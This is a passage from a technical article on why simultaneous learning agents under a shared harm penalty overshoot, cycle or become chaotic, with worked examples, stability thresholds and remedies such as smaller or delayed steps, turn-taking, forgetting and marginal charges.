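η(k + nλ) < 2.

Below 1, the agents approach the equilibrium from one side. Between 1 and 2, they overshoot every time, but by less and less. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

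The number of agents matters because an agent's slope changes faster when they all move. The slope falls by k + λ if the agent alone raises its activity by one unit, but by k + nλ if all n agents do. An agent that jumps to its best response takes a step of 1/(k + λ), which would be right if it alone were moving. In the base case that step is 0.5, which exceeds the four-agent limit of 2/5 = 0.4, so the four agents ended up in the cycle between 0 and 6.

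For forty agents the limit is 2/41, or about 0.049. The table shows results for a fixed step size of 0.1 and k = 1.

| Agents | λ | Largest stable step size | Factor at η = 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Converges without overshooting |
| 18 | 1 | 0.105 | −0.9 | Converges slowly, with overshoots |
| 40 | 1 | 0.049 | −3.1 | Cycles |
| 4 | 5 | 0.095 | −1.1 | Cycles |

In a test with four agents at λ = 1, a designer would see activity settle. Each agent would move from 12 to 7.2, 4.8, 3.6 and 3, halving its excess over the equilibrium at each step. Increasing only the number of agents, to forty, would make each one cycle between 0 and 1.2. These swings are individually small, but together they move total activity between 0 and 48. Harm averages 576, compared with about 69 at the equilibrium for forty agents.

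Raising the penalty weight would not change this cycle. An idle agent's slope is 12 whatever the weight, so all forty agents would still move to 1.2 and then back to zero. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.45 would bring the factor to −0.9 and let the agents converge. Harm would settle at about 319, a little over half its average in the cycle.

These limits are exact only for the quadratic example. For other smooth harm functions, the condition near an equilibrium has the same form, but λ is multiplied by the rate at which marginal harm rises there. If harm climbs steeply once a corridor is nearly full, that rate is high and the safe step is small. The regular two-round cycle is also specific to this example. Agents that gradually shift their probabilities between a few options can behave chaotically instead.

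## Can harm keep cycling when agents choose between a few options?

Many agents choose where to work rather than how much to do. Suppose 100 warehouse robots must each take one of two corridors in every round, and every trip is worth the same. With L₁ robots in the first corridor and L₂ in the second, harm is

H = (αL₁² + βL₂²)/2, where α + β = 1.

One more robot in the first corridor adds about αL₁ to the harm, and one more in the second adds about βL₂. If x is the share of robots that take the first corridor, these amounts are equal when x = β, and no robot then gains by switching. This equilibrium share, b, also minimizes the harm. It is 0.5 if the corridors are identical and 0.7 if α is 0.3, because the same number of robots then causes less harm in the first corridor than in the second.

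Suppose the robots learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule in machine learning and game theory. Each robot has a probability of choosing each corridor. After every round, it multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)^c, where c is what a robot adds to the penalty by using that corridor and ε is a learning rate between 0 and 1. It then rescales the two probabilities so they sum to 1. The corridor with the lower c therefore gains probability, and it gains more when the difference in c is larger. All the robots start with the same probabilities, update simultaneously and learn c for both corridors, including the one they did not take.

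### The map and its threshold

The rule is easiest to follow through the odds of choosing the first corridor, x/(1 − x), because rescaling doesn't affect them. With N robots and a penalty weight λ, the two costs differ by

λ[αNx − βN(1 − x)] = λN(x − b).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−a(x − b)), where a = λN ln(1/(1 − ε)). Solving for the new share gives

new x = x / [x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))].

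Chotibut and colleagues derived this map for drivers who respond only to their own delay, so their a combines only the population size and the learning rate. Under a shared penalty, a also includes the penalty weight λ. When ε is small, a is close to λNε, so doubling the number of robots has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight or the learning rate. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) makes the same point with a two-route example, where multiplying all the costs by a constant and dividing the step size by it leaves the dynamics unchanged.

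If the share is slightly off equilibrium, one update multiplies the error by 1 − ab(1 − b). This has the same form as the factor for gradient learners in the continuous example. The error shrinks if

a < 2/(b(1 − b)),

which is 8 for an even split, about 9.5 for b = 0.7 and about 22 for b = 0.9.

With identical corridors, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 11.3%, a fleet of 100 robots has an a of 12 and a factor of −2, so small deviations from the equilibrium double and change sign each round. If 52% of the robots start in the first corridor, its share in the following rounds is 46%, 58%, 35%, 77%, 12%, 93% and 7%, and it then keeps alternating between about 93% and 7%. Chotibut and colleagues proved that when the equilibrium is an even split and a is above 8, every start leads to such a two-round cycle, except for a countable set that lands exactly on the equilibrium. At this learning rate, only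 fleets of up to about 66 robots converge.

The next table keeps the fleet at 100 robots and varies only the penalty weight.

| λ | a | Share in the first corridor | Harm per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Settles at 50% | 1,250 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | Alternates between 17% and 83% | 1,792 |
| 1 | 12 | Alternates between 7% and 93% | 2,171 |
| 2 | 24 | Alternates between 0.3% and 99.7% | 2,487 |

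Total harm is the same in both rounds of each cycle, because the crowd only changes corridors. A chart of total harm would be flat but too high, as if the penalty were too weak. A designer who then raised λ would make the harm worse. Separate charts for the two corridors would show the swings. Lowering λ to 0.5 would end them without any loss here, because every trip has the same value and the equilibrium split doesn't depend on λ.

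### Uneven splits and chaos

When the equilibrium split is uneven, the first cycle becomes unstable as a increases. At b = 0.7, the share converges for a up to about 9.5, then alternates between two values, such as 46% and 94% at a = 12. Just below a = 13, the share starts to repeat every four rounds. Further increases double the cycle length repeatedly, at shorter and shorter intervals of a. This period doubling is a common route to chaos.

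Chotibut and colleagues proved that every uneven split becomes chaotic once a is large enough. Their definition of chaos, from Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, requires an uncountable set of starting points such that any two produce histories that come arbitrarily close together infinitely often but also keep moving apart. Small errors in measuring the current share can then ruin a long-range forecast, even though the rule contains no randomness. If an observer records only whether the robots are near equilibrium, overusing the first corridor or overusing the second, the number of possible records grows exponentially with their length, which is another sign of chaos.

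The proof relies on cycles of three rounds. Each round changes the logarithm of the odds by −a(x − b), so the share after three rounds is lower than at the start whenever the starting share and the next two add up to more than 3b. Suppose b is 0.3 and 20% of the robots start in the first corridor. That is below equilibrium, so if a is large, nearly all of them choose that corridor in the next round. The first two shares add up to about 1.2, which is more than 3b = 0.9, so the share after three rounds must be below 20%. A map that raises a share at first and has lowered it after three rounds must have a three-round cycle, and Li and Yorke proved that such a cycle implies chaos. The argument fails when the equilibrium is an even split (b = 0.5), because the starting share would have to be both below and above 0.5.

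A system that is chaotic in this sense can still look regular to an observer. In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) point out that if b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every start leads to a regular cycle of n rounds. For example, with b = 1/3 and a = 30, the first corridor is almost empty for two rounds and holds more than 99% of the robots in the third. Chaotic histories also exist, but a random start has zero probability of producing one. At other settings, such as a near 31.05 and b near 0.375, their computations indicate that no cycle attracts the robots and the share keeps varying irregularly. They also found settings with two different stable cycles, one of four rounds and one of six, so two identical fleets could behave differently if they started from different points.

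### Average use and average harm

Whether the share converges, cycles or behaves chaotically, its long-run average equals the equilibrium share b exactly. Over T rounds, the logarithm of the odds changes by −a times the sum of the deviations x − b. The share never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so this change stays within fixed limits however large T is. The average deviation is this change divided by −aT, so it tends to zero as T grows.

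It would be a mistake to conclude that the oscillation averages out. Each corridor in the a = 12 example holds 50 robots on average, as at equilibrium, but the harm averages 1.74 times its minimum. As in the four-agent example, swings raise the average because harm is convex, growing with the square of the load. For the two-corridor model, Chotibut and colleagues give the exact amount:

average harm / minimum harm = 1 + variance of x / (b(1 − b)).

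At a = 12, x is always about 0.43 away from 0.5, so its variance is 0.184. Dividing that by 0.25 gives the extra 0.74. The variance of a share with average b cannot exceed b(1 − b), so average harm in this model is at most twice the minimum. For an even split, average harm approaches that limit as a grows. The limit equals the harm of putting every robot in the same corridor all the time.

A sensor in one corridor would record an average of 50 robots per round, but the average robot would travel in a corridor containing 87 robots, because most robots are in the more crowded corridor in every round. A designer who checked only each corridor's average use or average cost would find the equilibrium values and might conclude that the system had converged.

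Steeper costs make the gap much larger. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies two identical routes whose cost grows as the p-th power of their load. Total cost is 2^p times higher when everyone takes one route than when they split evenly, and the time-average total cost approaches this multiple of the optimum as the effective step size grows. With p = 4, the multiple is 16. The largest safe learning rate also shrinks in proportion to 1/N^p, where N is the population size, so with p = 4, doubling the population would require a rate 16 times smaller.

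### No-regret learning and the price of anarchy

Two ideas from game theory, the price of anarchy and regret, seem to rule out such losses. The price of anarchy is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. For large populations on networks with linear delays, it is at most 4/3. For the two corridors it is 1, because the only equilibrium is also the best outcome. Regret is an agent's loss minus the loss it would have had by always using the best single option. A learning method is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero whatever the other agents do. Tim Roughgarden showed that many bounds on the price of anarchy apply to no-regret learners even if they never reach an equilibrium.

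Multiplicative weights has this property only if the learning rate shrinks over time. Chotibut and colleagues proved that with a fixed rate, average regret in the two-route model equals N times the variance of x. In the cycle at a = 12, a robot adds an average of 43.4 to the penalty per round. It would have added only 25 per round if it alone had stayed in one corridor throughout. Its average regret therefore stays at 18.4 per round, so the guarantee never applies.

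Shrinking the learning rate over time restores the guarantee, though it may take many rounds. Suppose ε is 1/√t in round t, a common schedule, and λ = 1. Then a is roughly N/√t, and for an even split it stays above 8 until about round (N/8)², which is round 156 for 100 robots and round 15,600 for 1,000. If the population grows in proportion to √t, a never falls and the system can stay unstable forever. Chotibut and colleagues add that theorists often hide this delay by rescaling losses so that the largest possible loss counts as 1. The remaining regret then looks small because it is measured relative to the worst congestion the whole population could cause.

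A designer might prevent the cycling by choosing a suitable learning rate. In the example with 100 robots, a rate of about 4% gives a = 4 and a factor of zero, and the robots would reach equilibrium almost at once. Piliouras and colleagues accept that such a rate exists but argue that independent agents can't find it, because it depends on the exact size of the population and on how steeply costs rise. Their argument is convincing for commuters but weaker for a warehouse whose owner knows how many robots it has. It is stronger if several firms' robots share the corridors, or if the owner buys more robots without changing the learning rate.

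### Which learning rules cycle?

A small change to the update rule can determine whether agents converge. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, compared two rules that textbooks often treat as interchangeable: the exponential rule used above, which multiplies a probability by (1 − ε)^c, and a linear rule, which multiplies it by 1 − εc. In every congestion game, the linear rule makes the expected potential fall each round until the agents reach a fixed point, even though they all update simultaneously and may have different learning rates. If the fixed points are isolated and every option starts with a positive probability, the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium.

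The exponential rule can fail to converge with only two agents. In the first example from Palaiopanos and colleagues, two agents choose between two identical resources and start with the same probabilities. The learning rate is extremely high, 1 − e^(−10), which corresponds to a = 10 in the map above. Almost every such start leads to a cycle in which both agents' probability of choosing the first resource alternates between about 14% and 86%. The linear rule converges at the same learning rate. In a second example, with unequal resource costs, a = 24 and b = 0.75, the exponential rule is chaotic and the linear rule again converges. By contrast, two agents in the continuous example reached equilibrium by simultaneous best responses at any penalty weight.

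The linear rule requires only that 1 − εc be positive for every possible cost c. For the fleet of 100 robots with λ = 1, a corridor containing all of them has a cost of 50, so ε must be below 2%. The exponential rule is stable for the same fleet with ε up to 7.7%. Much of the linear rule's safety in large populations therefore comes from a condition that forces the learning rate down as the population grows. The designer still has to know the largest possible cost to set ε.

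Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, found similar differences among three rules: exponential weights, a model of biological selection, and a model in which agents imitate one another. All three behave identically in the limit of infinitely small steps, but with steps of ordinary size they can differ widely, even in simple games with two options.

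Replacing multiplicative weights with another common method may not prevent chaos. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the results to a family of methods called follow-the-regularised-leader. In each round, an agent picks the probabilities that minimise the total loss over all past rounds, weighted by the learning rate, plus a term called the regulariser, which discourages extreme probabilities. A regulariser based on entropy produces multiplicative weights. The equilibrium is stable when a is below 2r″(b), where r″ is the second derivative of the regulariser r(x). The entropy regulariser gives the familiar limit of 2/(b(1 − b)). Another standard choice, the log barrier, raises the limit for an even split from 8 to 16. A different regulariser can therefore allow larger steps, but for every method in the family,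 uneven splits still become chaotic when a is large enough.

The same work also shows that a system can return to equilibrium after a small disturbance but behave chaotically after a large one, so testing only small disturbances can miss the chaos. With one specially constructed regulariser, b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, the equilibrium is stable and nearby starts return to it, but other starts produce chaos. This can't happen with entropy or the log barrier, because with these regularisers a stable equilibrium attracts every start that gives both options some probability.

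The 2021 proof does not cover regularisers based on squared distance, which lead to ordinary gradient steps on the probabilities. Piliouras and colleagues later showed that those steps can also produce chaos.

### Identical agents, full information and a fixed rate

The two-corridor map assumes that all the robots learn at the same rate. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* that instability and chaos can persist even when agents have different beliefs and learning rates. The time average of the whole population still converges to equilibrium, but that of a single agent may not, so an owner who inspected one robot's record could get a false picture of the fleet.

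Agents that adjust their own learning rates aren't necessarily safer. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023), each agent chooses between two routes and adjusts its learning rate using a measure similar to regret. Agents favour high rates to explore more when the routes seem similar. The routes always seem similar near equilibrium, so agents favour high rates there. Forgetting old costs is more promising. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that it can prevent chaos.

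Full information is the hardest assumption to reconcile with a shared penalty. The robots in the model know what they would have been charged in each corridor, whereas an independent learner sees only its own charge and must try both corridors repeatedly to estimate the difference. The theorems don't cover learners with such limited information. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Neither multiplicative weights nor a version that learns only from the chosen option reached equilibrium, and both did worse than simple greedy rules. Appavoo and colleagues attributed these results mainly to slow stabilisation, so the simulations are evidence of poor convergence under limited information rather than of the cycles the map predicts.

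## What makes the oscillation die out?

Agents overshoot because they all correct the same error at once. The remedies either make the joint correction smaller or let agents see one another's corrections before they act. All of them have drawbacks, usually slower adaptation.

### Smaller moves

If each agent closes only a fraction α of the gap to its best response per round, four agents in the base case converge when α is below 0.8. At α = 0.4, they correct an error in the total in a single round.

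A smaller α makes differences between the agents fade more slowly. If the total is already right but some agents work too much and others too little, each round multiplies these differences by 1 − αk/(k + λ). At α = 0.4 this factor is 0.8, and the differences halve in about three rounds. Forty agents need an α of about 0.049 to correct the total in one round, and their differences then take about 28 rounds to halve. In the meantime, harm is at its equilibrium level, but the busiest agents are doing work that would be worth more if the others did it.

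### Taking turns

Agents can take larger steps when they take turns. In the main example, an agent's reward is quadratic in its own activity, so it rises whenever the agent ends up closer to its best response, even if it overshoots. The potential Φ rises by the same amount. An agent moving alone can therefore move by up to twice the gap to its best response, compared with 0.8 of the gap when all four agents move together. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) studies players who move one at a time, in any order, and may overshoot their best responses as long as they get closer to them.

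Agents need a schedule to take turns, but random timing can replace the schedule. *Population Games With Erlang Clocks* (2022) describes the standard model, in which each agent revises its choice at random times set by its own Poisson process, so two agents almost never revise at the same instant. Random timing helps only if the agents can see one another's latest changes. If forty agents each revise once a minute on average and a harm reading takes six seconds to reach an agent, about four other agents revise before it arrives.

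Requiring a minimum gain for each move can end the chase in the two-site game, which has no exact potential and in which the chase continues under turn-taking alone. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) considers games with an approximate potential, whose changes match each agent's gains to within some maximum error. One agent moves at a time, and only if it gains more than that error plus a small margin. Every move then raises the approximate potential by at least the margin, so the agents stop after finitely many moves. In the two-site game the error is 2. Agent 2 gains 2 + λ by moving away, which is enough if the margin is below λ. Agent 1 would gain only 2 − λ by following, so it forgoes that gain and stays where it is, which ends the chase.

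### Inertia and log-linear learning

The oscillation can also die out when agents revise in the same round, if each agent often repeats its last action. With this inertia, an agent moves to its best response with probability p in each round. On average, the common error then changes as if every agent had moved a fraction p of the way to its best response.

In a finite potential game, inertia also guarantees that the agents eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. There is always some chance that only one agent moves, so the agents will at some point complete a sequence of single-agent improvements that ends at an equilibrium. If they move only when they strictly gain, they then stay there. Reaching the equilibrium can take a very long time, however. With forty agents and p = 0.5, exactly one agent moves about once in 27 billion rounds. With p = 1/40, this happens in 37% of rounds.

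Inertia may leave the agents at a poor equilibrium. Log-linear learning makes the best one likely. At each step, one randomly picked agent revises its action. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the reward the action would bring if the others kept theirs and β is how strongly the agent favours better actions. In the long run, the agents spend time in each combination of actions in proportion to e^(βΦ), so with a high β they are nearly always where Φ is highest. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) reviews this result, which goes back to Lawrence Blume in 1993.

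The two robots that could get stuck on the long route, where Φ is 2 instead of 10, show the price.

| β | Share of time with both on the short route | Average number of revisions to escape from the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 43 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 810 |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | 325,000 |

The first robot to switch loses 6, so the pair can escape only through a mistake, and a high β makes mistakes rare.

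These long-run shares depend on one agent revising at a time. If all four agents in the main example revised in every round with a high β, each would almost always choose its best response to the previous round, and they would stay in the cycle between 0 and 6. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) examines how far the one-at-a-time rule can be relaxed while the agents still favour only the maximum of the potential. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one possibility, in which each agent decides independently whether to revise. If four agents each do so with a probability of 5%, then 92% of the rounds with any revision have only one. With a higher β, agents must revise even less often, because the long-run outcome then depends on very unlikely mistakes and stays the same only if joint moves are even less likely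 than those mistakes.

Log-linear learning also needs more information than an independent learner has, because the agent must know what every action would earn. In a variant called binary log-linear learning, the agent compares its current action with just one alternative. The 2018 paper cites a theorem by Marden and Shamma that, under two assumptions, this variant still favours the maximum of the potential. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) studies agents that all choose simultaneously and learn from payoffs alone. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every starting point, some sequence of single-agent improvements leads to an equilibrium, which is true of all finite potential games.

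### Steps that shrink over time

Agents that don't know the safe step size can begin with large steps and reduce them. Suppose forty gradient learners use a step of 0.1/√t in round t. The safe limit for this group is about 0.049, so their steps are below it from round 5 onwards. But the steps must not shrink too quickly. If they started at 0.1 and halved every round, they would add up to only 0.2, and the agents would stop with about four fifths of their initial differences remaining.

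Adding agents can cancel the effect, as in the two-corridor model. A step of 0.1/√t is stable for up to about 20√t agents, which is 200 in round 100 and 2,000 in round 10,000.

Chotibut and colleagues also object that steps which shrink forever are an artificial model of how people learn, because learning nearly stops once the steps are small enough. Shrinking steps can still work for software, but this slowdown is a drawback. Robots whose steps have been shrinking for a year would barely react to a newly opened corridor. Their owner could restart the schedule whenever the fleet or the building changes, but each restart would cause some overshooting.

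Agents could instead adjust their learning rates based on their own results. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* discusses a method called Win or Learn Fast, in which an agent learns faster when it is losing. This method stabilises games with two agents and two actions, but each agent needs to know its own equilibrium strategy in advance. The paper's proof of chaos covers learning rates that always stay above a fixed minimum, so it doesn't apply to rates that shrink to zero.

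### Forgetting old experience

In the two-corridor model, multiplicative weights gives every past round the same importance. Suppose instead that the weight of each past round shrinks by a fraction σ with every new round. The update becomes

new x = x^(1−σ) / [x^(1−σ) + (1 − x)^(1−σ) e^(a(x − b))].

At σ = 0 this is the earlier map, and at σ = 1 only the last round counts. An entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices random, can produce the same formula. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) calls σ both an exploration parameter and a discount factor.

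Forgetting can replace chaos with a regular cycle, which makes the harm easier to predict but does not stop it from oscillating. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* proves that when a is large enough and b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle. At σ = 0.5, this range includes any split between one third and two thirds. More uneven splits still become chaotic.

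Forgetting makes the swings begin at a lower value of a. For an even split, the limit on a falls from 8 to 4(2 − σ), which is 6 at σ = 0.5. For b = 0.7, it falls from about 9.5 to about 6.6. Forgetting also makes every split unstable above a certain value of a, whereas without it, for any given a, a sufficiently uneven split is stable.

The resting point moves as well. It satisfies

x = b + (σ/a) ln((1 − x)/x),

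which always puts it between b and an even split. With b = 0.7, σ = 0.5 and a = 6, the robots settle with 65% of them in the first corridor instead of 70%, and harm is about 1% above its minimum. At a = 1 they settle at 57%, and harm is about 8% above its minimum. Since a includes the penalty weight and the learning rate, a designer who lowers either of them to stop the oscillation also moves the robots further from the best split.

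### Differences between the agents

Whether differences between agents keep them from overshooting together depends on how they differ. If some agents in the main example valued their first unit of activity at 10 and others at 14, they would settle at different levels, but their best responses would have the same slope as before. A common error would grow just as fast, as long as all the agents remained active. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky similarly found that differences in the quality of firms' products don't change the number of firms at which the market becomes unstable, unless the weaker firms stop producing.

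Whether the oscillation dies out depends roughly on the sum of the agents' step sizes, so some agents can take larger steps if others take smaller ones. Four gradient learners with equal steps must keep each step below 0.4, but two of them can take steps of 0.6 if the other two take steps of 0.1.

The same holds for the two corridors. Bielawski and colleagues proved that robots with different learning rates converge if every robot's a is below 8. Near an equilibrium where each robot uses both corridors equally often, an average a below 8 is enough. But different learning rates don't prevent chaos if the corridors have different costs and everyone learns fast. In one of their simulations, 999 types of agents with values of a from 6 to 42 still behaved irregularly after 20,000 rounds.

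Mixing decision rules doesn't dependably stop the oscillation either. It can widen the stable range, as in *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors*, but *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* finds the old three-firm limit on stability "quite robust" when firms can switch between rules. The main example helps reconcile these results. One agent that correctly predicts the others can steady a group of four but not a group of eight, so a different rule helps only if enough agents follow it to weaken the whole group's reaction.

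### Late measurements

All the limits so far assume that agents react to the latest round. Suppose that gradient learners react to slopes that are one round old. Let E be the error in total activity and g = η(k + nλ), which must stay below 2 when information is fresh. With information one round old,

new E = E − g × (previous E).

If the error is multiplied by z each round, then z² − z + g = 0. When g is above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √g, since their product is g. The error then oscillates, and the oscillation dies out only if g is below 1. When g is smaller than 1/4, the error dies out without oscillating. One round of delay thus halves the largest stable step for four agents, from 0.4 to 0.2. If each agent knows its own current activity and only the harm reading is late, the largest stable step is 0.25.

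For a delay of m rounds, the condition is g < 2 sin(π/(4m + 2)). In the base case with four agents, this gives the following limits.

| Delay in rounds | Largest stable step | Length of the wave at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.124 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.057 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.030 | 42 rounds |

Long delays also make the oscillation harder to recognise. Someone who watched only ten rounds of a 22-round wave might take it for a steady trend.

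When agents adjust continuously, the oscillation dies out only if gain × delay stays below π/2, or about 1.57. The gain is how fast the agents reduce an error, per unit of error. At the limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, just late enough to sustain the oscillation. McManus and Quandt found stability at any adjustment speed because the firms in their model reacted without delay.

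The same rule appears in a model of waiting lines. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, let customers choose between two queues on the basis of how long each queue was some time ago. If customers arrive at rate r and each one leaves at rate s, oscillation begins at a delay of

2 arccos(−2s/r) / √(r² − 4s²).

With s = 0 the critical delay is π/r. The gain is r/2, so gain × delay is exactly π/2. With r = 10 and s = 1 the critical delay is about 0.36. In calculations by Pender and colleagues, the queues evened out at a delay of 0.34 and kept oscillating at 0.4. Such delays occur in practice. They show a Florida hospital's website where the emergency-room waiting time was already 20 minutes old.

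They also proved that showing customers a moving average of the queue length can cause oscillations. Averaging noisy harm readings before charging for them could do the same, because an average is partly old information.

Adding the trend to a late reading may help damp the oscillation. In *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019), customers learn each queue's length and how fast it is changing, and the right weight on the rate of change maximises the delay at which the queues stay stable. A poorly chosen weight can reduce stability, as when the four agents use slopes that are one round old and add the full change from the previous round, which lowers the largest stable step from 0.2 to about 0.12.

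### Games without a potential

Some games have a single stable equilibrium although they have no potential. J. Ben Rosen gave a sufficient condition in 1965. Let v_i(x) be the slope of agent i's reward with respect to its own activity when the agents' activities are x. Rosen's monotonicity condition requires that for any two different sets of activities x and y,

Σ (x_i − y_i)(v_i(x) − v_i(y)) < 0.

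Moving from y to x must therefore change the slopes so that, on balance, they push the agents back towards y.

Rosen's condition allows only one equilibrium. Suppose x and y were two different equilibria. No agent at x would gain by moving towards y, so Σ (y_i − x_i)v_i(x) would be at most zero, and likewise Σ (x_i − y_i)v_i(y). Adding the two and changing the sign shows that the sum in Rosen's condition would be at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

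It also explains why small steps lead to the equilibrium. If y is the equilibrium and every agent takes a gradient step of size η, the squared distance to y changes by

2η Σ (x_i − y_i)v_i(x) + η² Σ v_i(x)².

Under Rosen's condition, the first term is negative. The second is positive but shrinks with the square of η. So if the rewards are smooth and have enough curvature, a small enough step always brings the agents closer.

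In the main example, v_i = 12 − kx_i − λX. If d_i is the difference between x_i and y_i, and D is the sum of these differences, Rosen's sum is

−k Σ d_i² − λD²,

which is negative whenever k is positive. The penalty contributes the second term. More generally, a shared penalty on any convex harm can only help to satisfy the condition. But the step size that the distance argument guarantees is 2k/(k + nλ)², or 0.08 for four agents, far below the true limit of 0.4. A designer who relies on monotonicity alone has to accept much slower learning than one who knows that the game has a potential.

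Small simultaneous gradient steps can converge even when taking turns playing best responses does not. In one example, x₁ and x₂ are two agents' activities measured from their equilibrium levels. Agent 1 wants to follow agent 2, while agent 2 wants to avoid agent 1, so v₁ = −x₁ + 3x₂ and v₂ = −x₂ − 3x₁. Rosen's sum is −d₁² − d₂², so the condition holds, and simultaneous gradient steps converge when the step size is below 0.2. If the agents take turns playing best responses, agent 1 moves to 3x₂ and agent 2 then moves to −9x₂, so the distance from equilibrium grows ninefold each round.

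Without the curvature that makes each agent's reward level off, even small steps may not stop the oscillation. If the two agents in the two-site game adjust their probabilities without a penalty, Rosen's sum is zero, and plain gradient steps of any fixed size spiral away from the equilibrium until the probabilities reach their limits. Forgetting or an entropy bonus supplies the missing curvature. Agents can also damp the oscillation by predicting their next reward from recent ones, but delays make this harder. *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which any delay worsens convergence, and shows that putting more weight on the prediction can offset this.

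In *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction*, Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2026) worked out how much predicting ahead helps in a class of two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players predict one round ahead, the step size in the proof shrinks with the square of the delay, and doubling a long delay multiplies the bound on convergence time by about 32. If they predict further ahead, the steps can be larger, and doubling the delay multiplies the bound by little more than 4. These results don't necessarily apply to a shared penalty, under which extrapolation made the four agents less stable.

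### Testing with a small disturbance

Designers seldom know how steeply harm rises or how strongly each agent reacts, so they may be unable to calculate these limits. They can still measure how a small common error changes from one round to the next, which is what the limits describe. Once the agents have settled, designers can raise every agent's activity by the same small amount for one round and then let the agents react. If the agents' reaction leaves total activity further from its resting level than the disturbance did, the oscillation will grow.

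Suppose the designer raises the total by 0.4 in the main example. Four agents that jump to their best responses leave it 0.6 too low in the next round. This error is larger than the original, so the system is unstable. Four gradient learners with a step of 0.1 leave it 0.2 too high, half the original error, and will converge. With noisy agents, the designer would repeat the test and average the results. Adding a scripted robot instead of moving the agents themselves would make the system look more unstable than it is. The best-responding agents would cut their total by 0.8, because each would react to all of the robot's activity, whereas an agent that is moved doesn't react to its own share of the increase.

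The disturbance has to match the way the agents might oscillate. With two corridors, the designer should move robots from one to the other, because the total number of robots is fixed. If readings arrive late, one round is too short a test, so the designer should check whether successive peaks grow or shrink. The designer should also try a few larger disturbances, since small ones can fail to reveal chaos.

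Repeating the test with different numbers of agents can show where the limit is before the system reaches it. For the gradient learners with a step of 0.1, the remaining error is 50% of the disturbance with four agents and 10% with eight. It falls by 10 percentage points with each extra agent, so it reaches −100% at nineteen agents, where the swings no longer die out.

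## Does it matter how the penalty is divided among the agents?

So far, each agent has been penalized for the whole harm, so the four agents' penalties together count it four times. A designer could instead penalize each agent only for the harm it adds, or divide a single penalty for the whole harm among the agents. The table compares four rules in the main example with λ = 1. As before, X is total activity and S is the combined activity of the other three agents.

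| Rule | Charge to agent i | Equilibrium harm | Sum of all charges | Total benefit minus harm | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty to each | X²/2 | 46 | 184 | 57.6 | −1.5 |
| Marginal charge | X²/2 − S²/2 | 46 | 81 | 57.6 | −1.5 |
| Equal share | X²/8 | 288 | 288 | −72 | −0.6 |
| Share in proportion to activity | x_iX/2 | 94 | 94 | 47.0 | −0.75 |

The last column gives the factor by which simultaneous best responses multiply an error that all agents share. The agents converge if this factor is between −1 and 1.

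Under the equal share, an agent that causes one more unit of harm raises its own penalty by a quarter of a unit. It therefore behaves as it would under the full penalty with λ = 0.25, and works at 6. Under the proportional share, its best response is 6 − S/4, which leads to each agent working at 3.43.

Convergence alone is a poor reason to choose a rule. Under the equal share, the agents settle at a harm of 288. They cycle between 0 and 6 under the full penalty, but harm averages 144 and the balance of benefit and harm is better.

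### The same incentive with less noise

A marginal charge is the harm that would disappear if the agent were absent or took some default action. Researchers in multi-agent learning call the corresponding reward a difference reward. With absence as the default, agent i's charge is X²/2 − S²/2. The agent can't change S²/2, so the difference in reward between any two of its actions is the same as under the full penalty. The best responses, equilibrium, potential and overshoot are therefore also the same. This holds for any harm function, because the subtracted term depends only on what the other agents do.

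The marginal charge does reduce what each agent pays at equilibrium, from the full penalty of 46.08 to 20.16, so its reward is 5.76 rather than −20.16. An owner who could withdraw a robot from the scheme would keep it in under the marginal charge but might remove it under the full penalty.

The marginal charge is also easier to learn from. In the earlier example, an agent cut its activity but received a larger penalty because the others did more. Under the marginal charge, its penalty would have fallen slightly, from 20.16 to 20. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early work on such rewards, describes the subtraction as removing some of the noise of the other agents' activity and leaving the signal of the agent's own effect.

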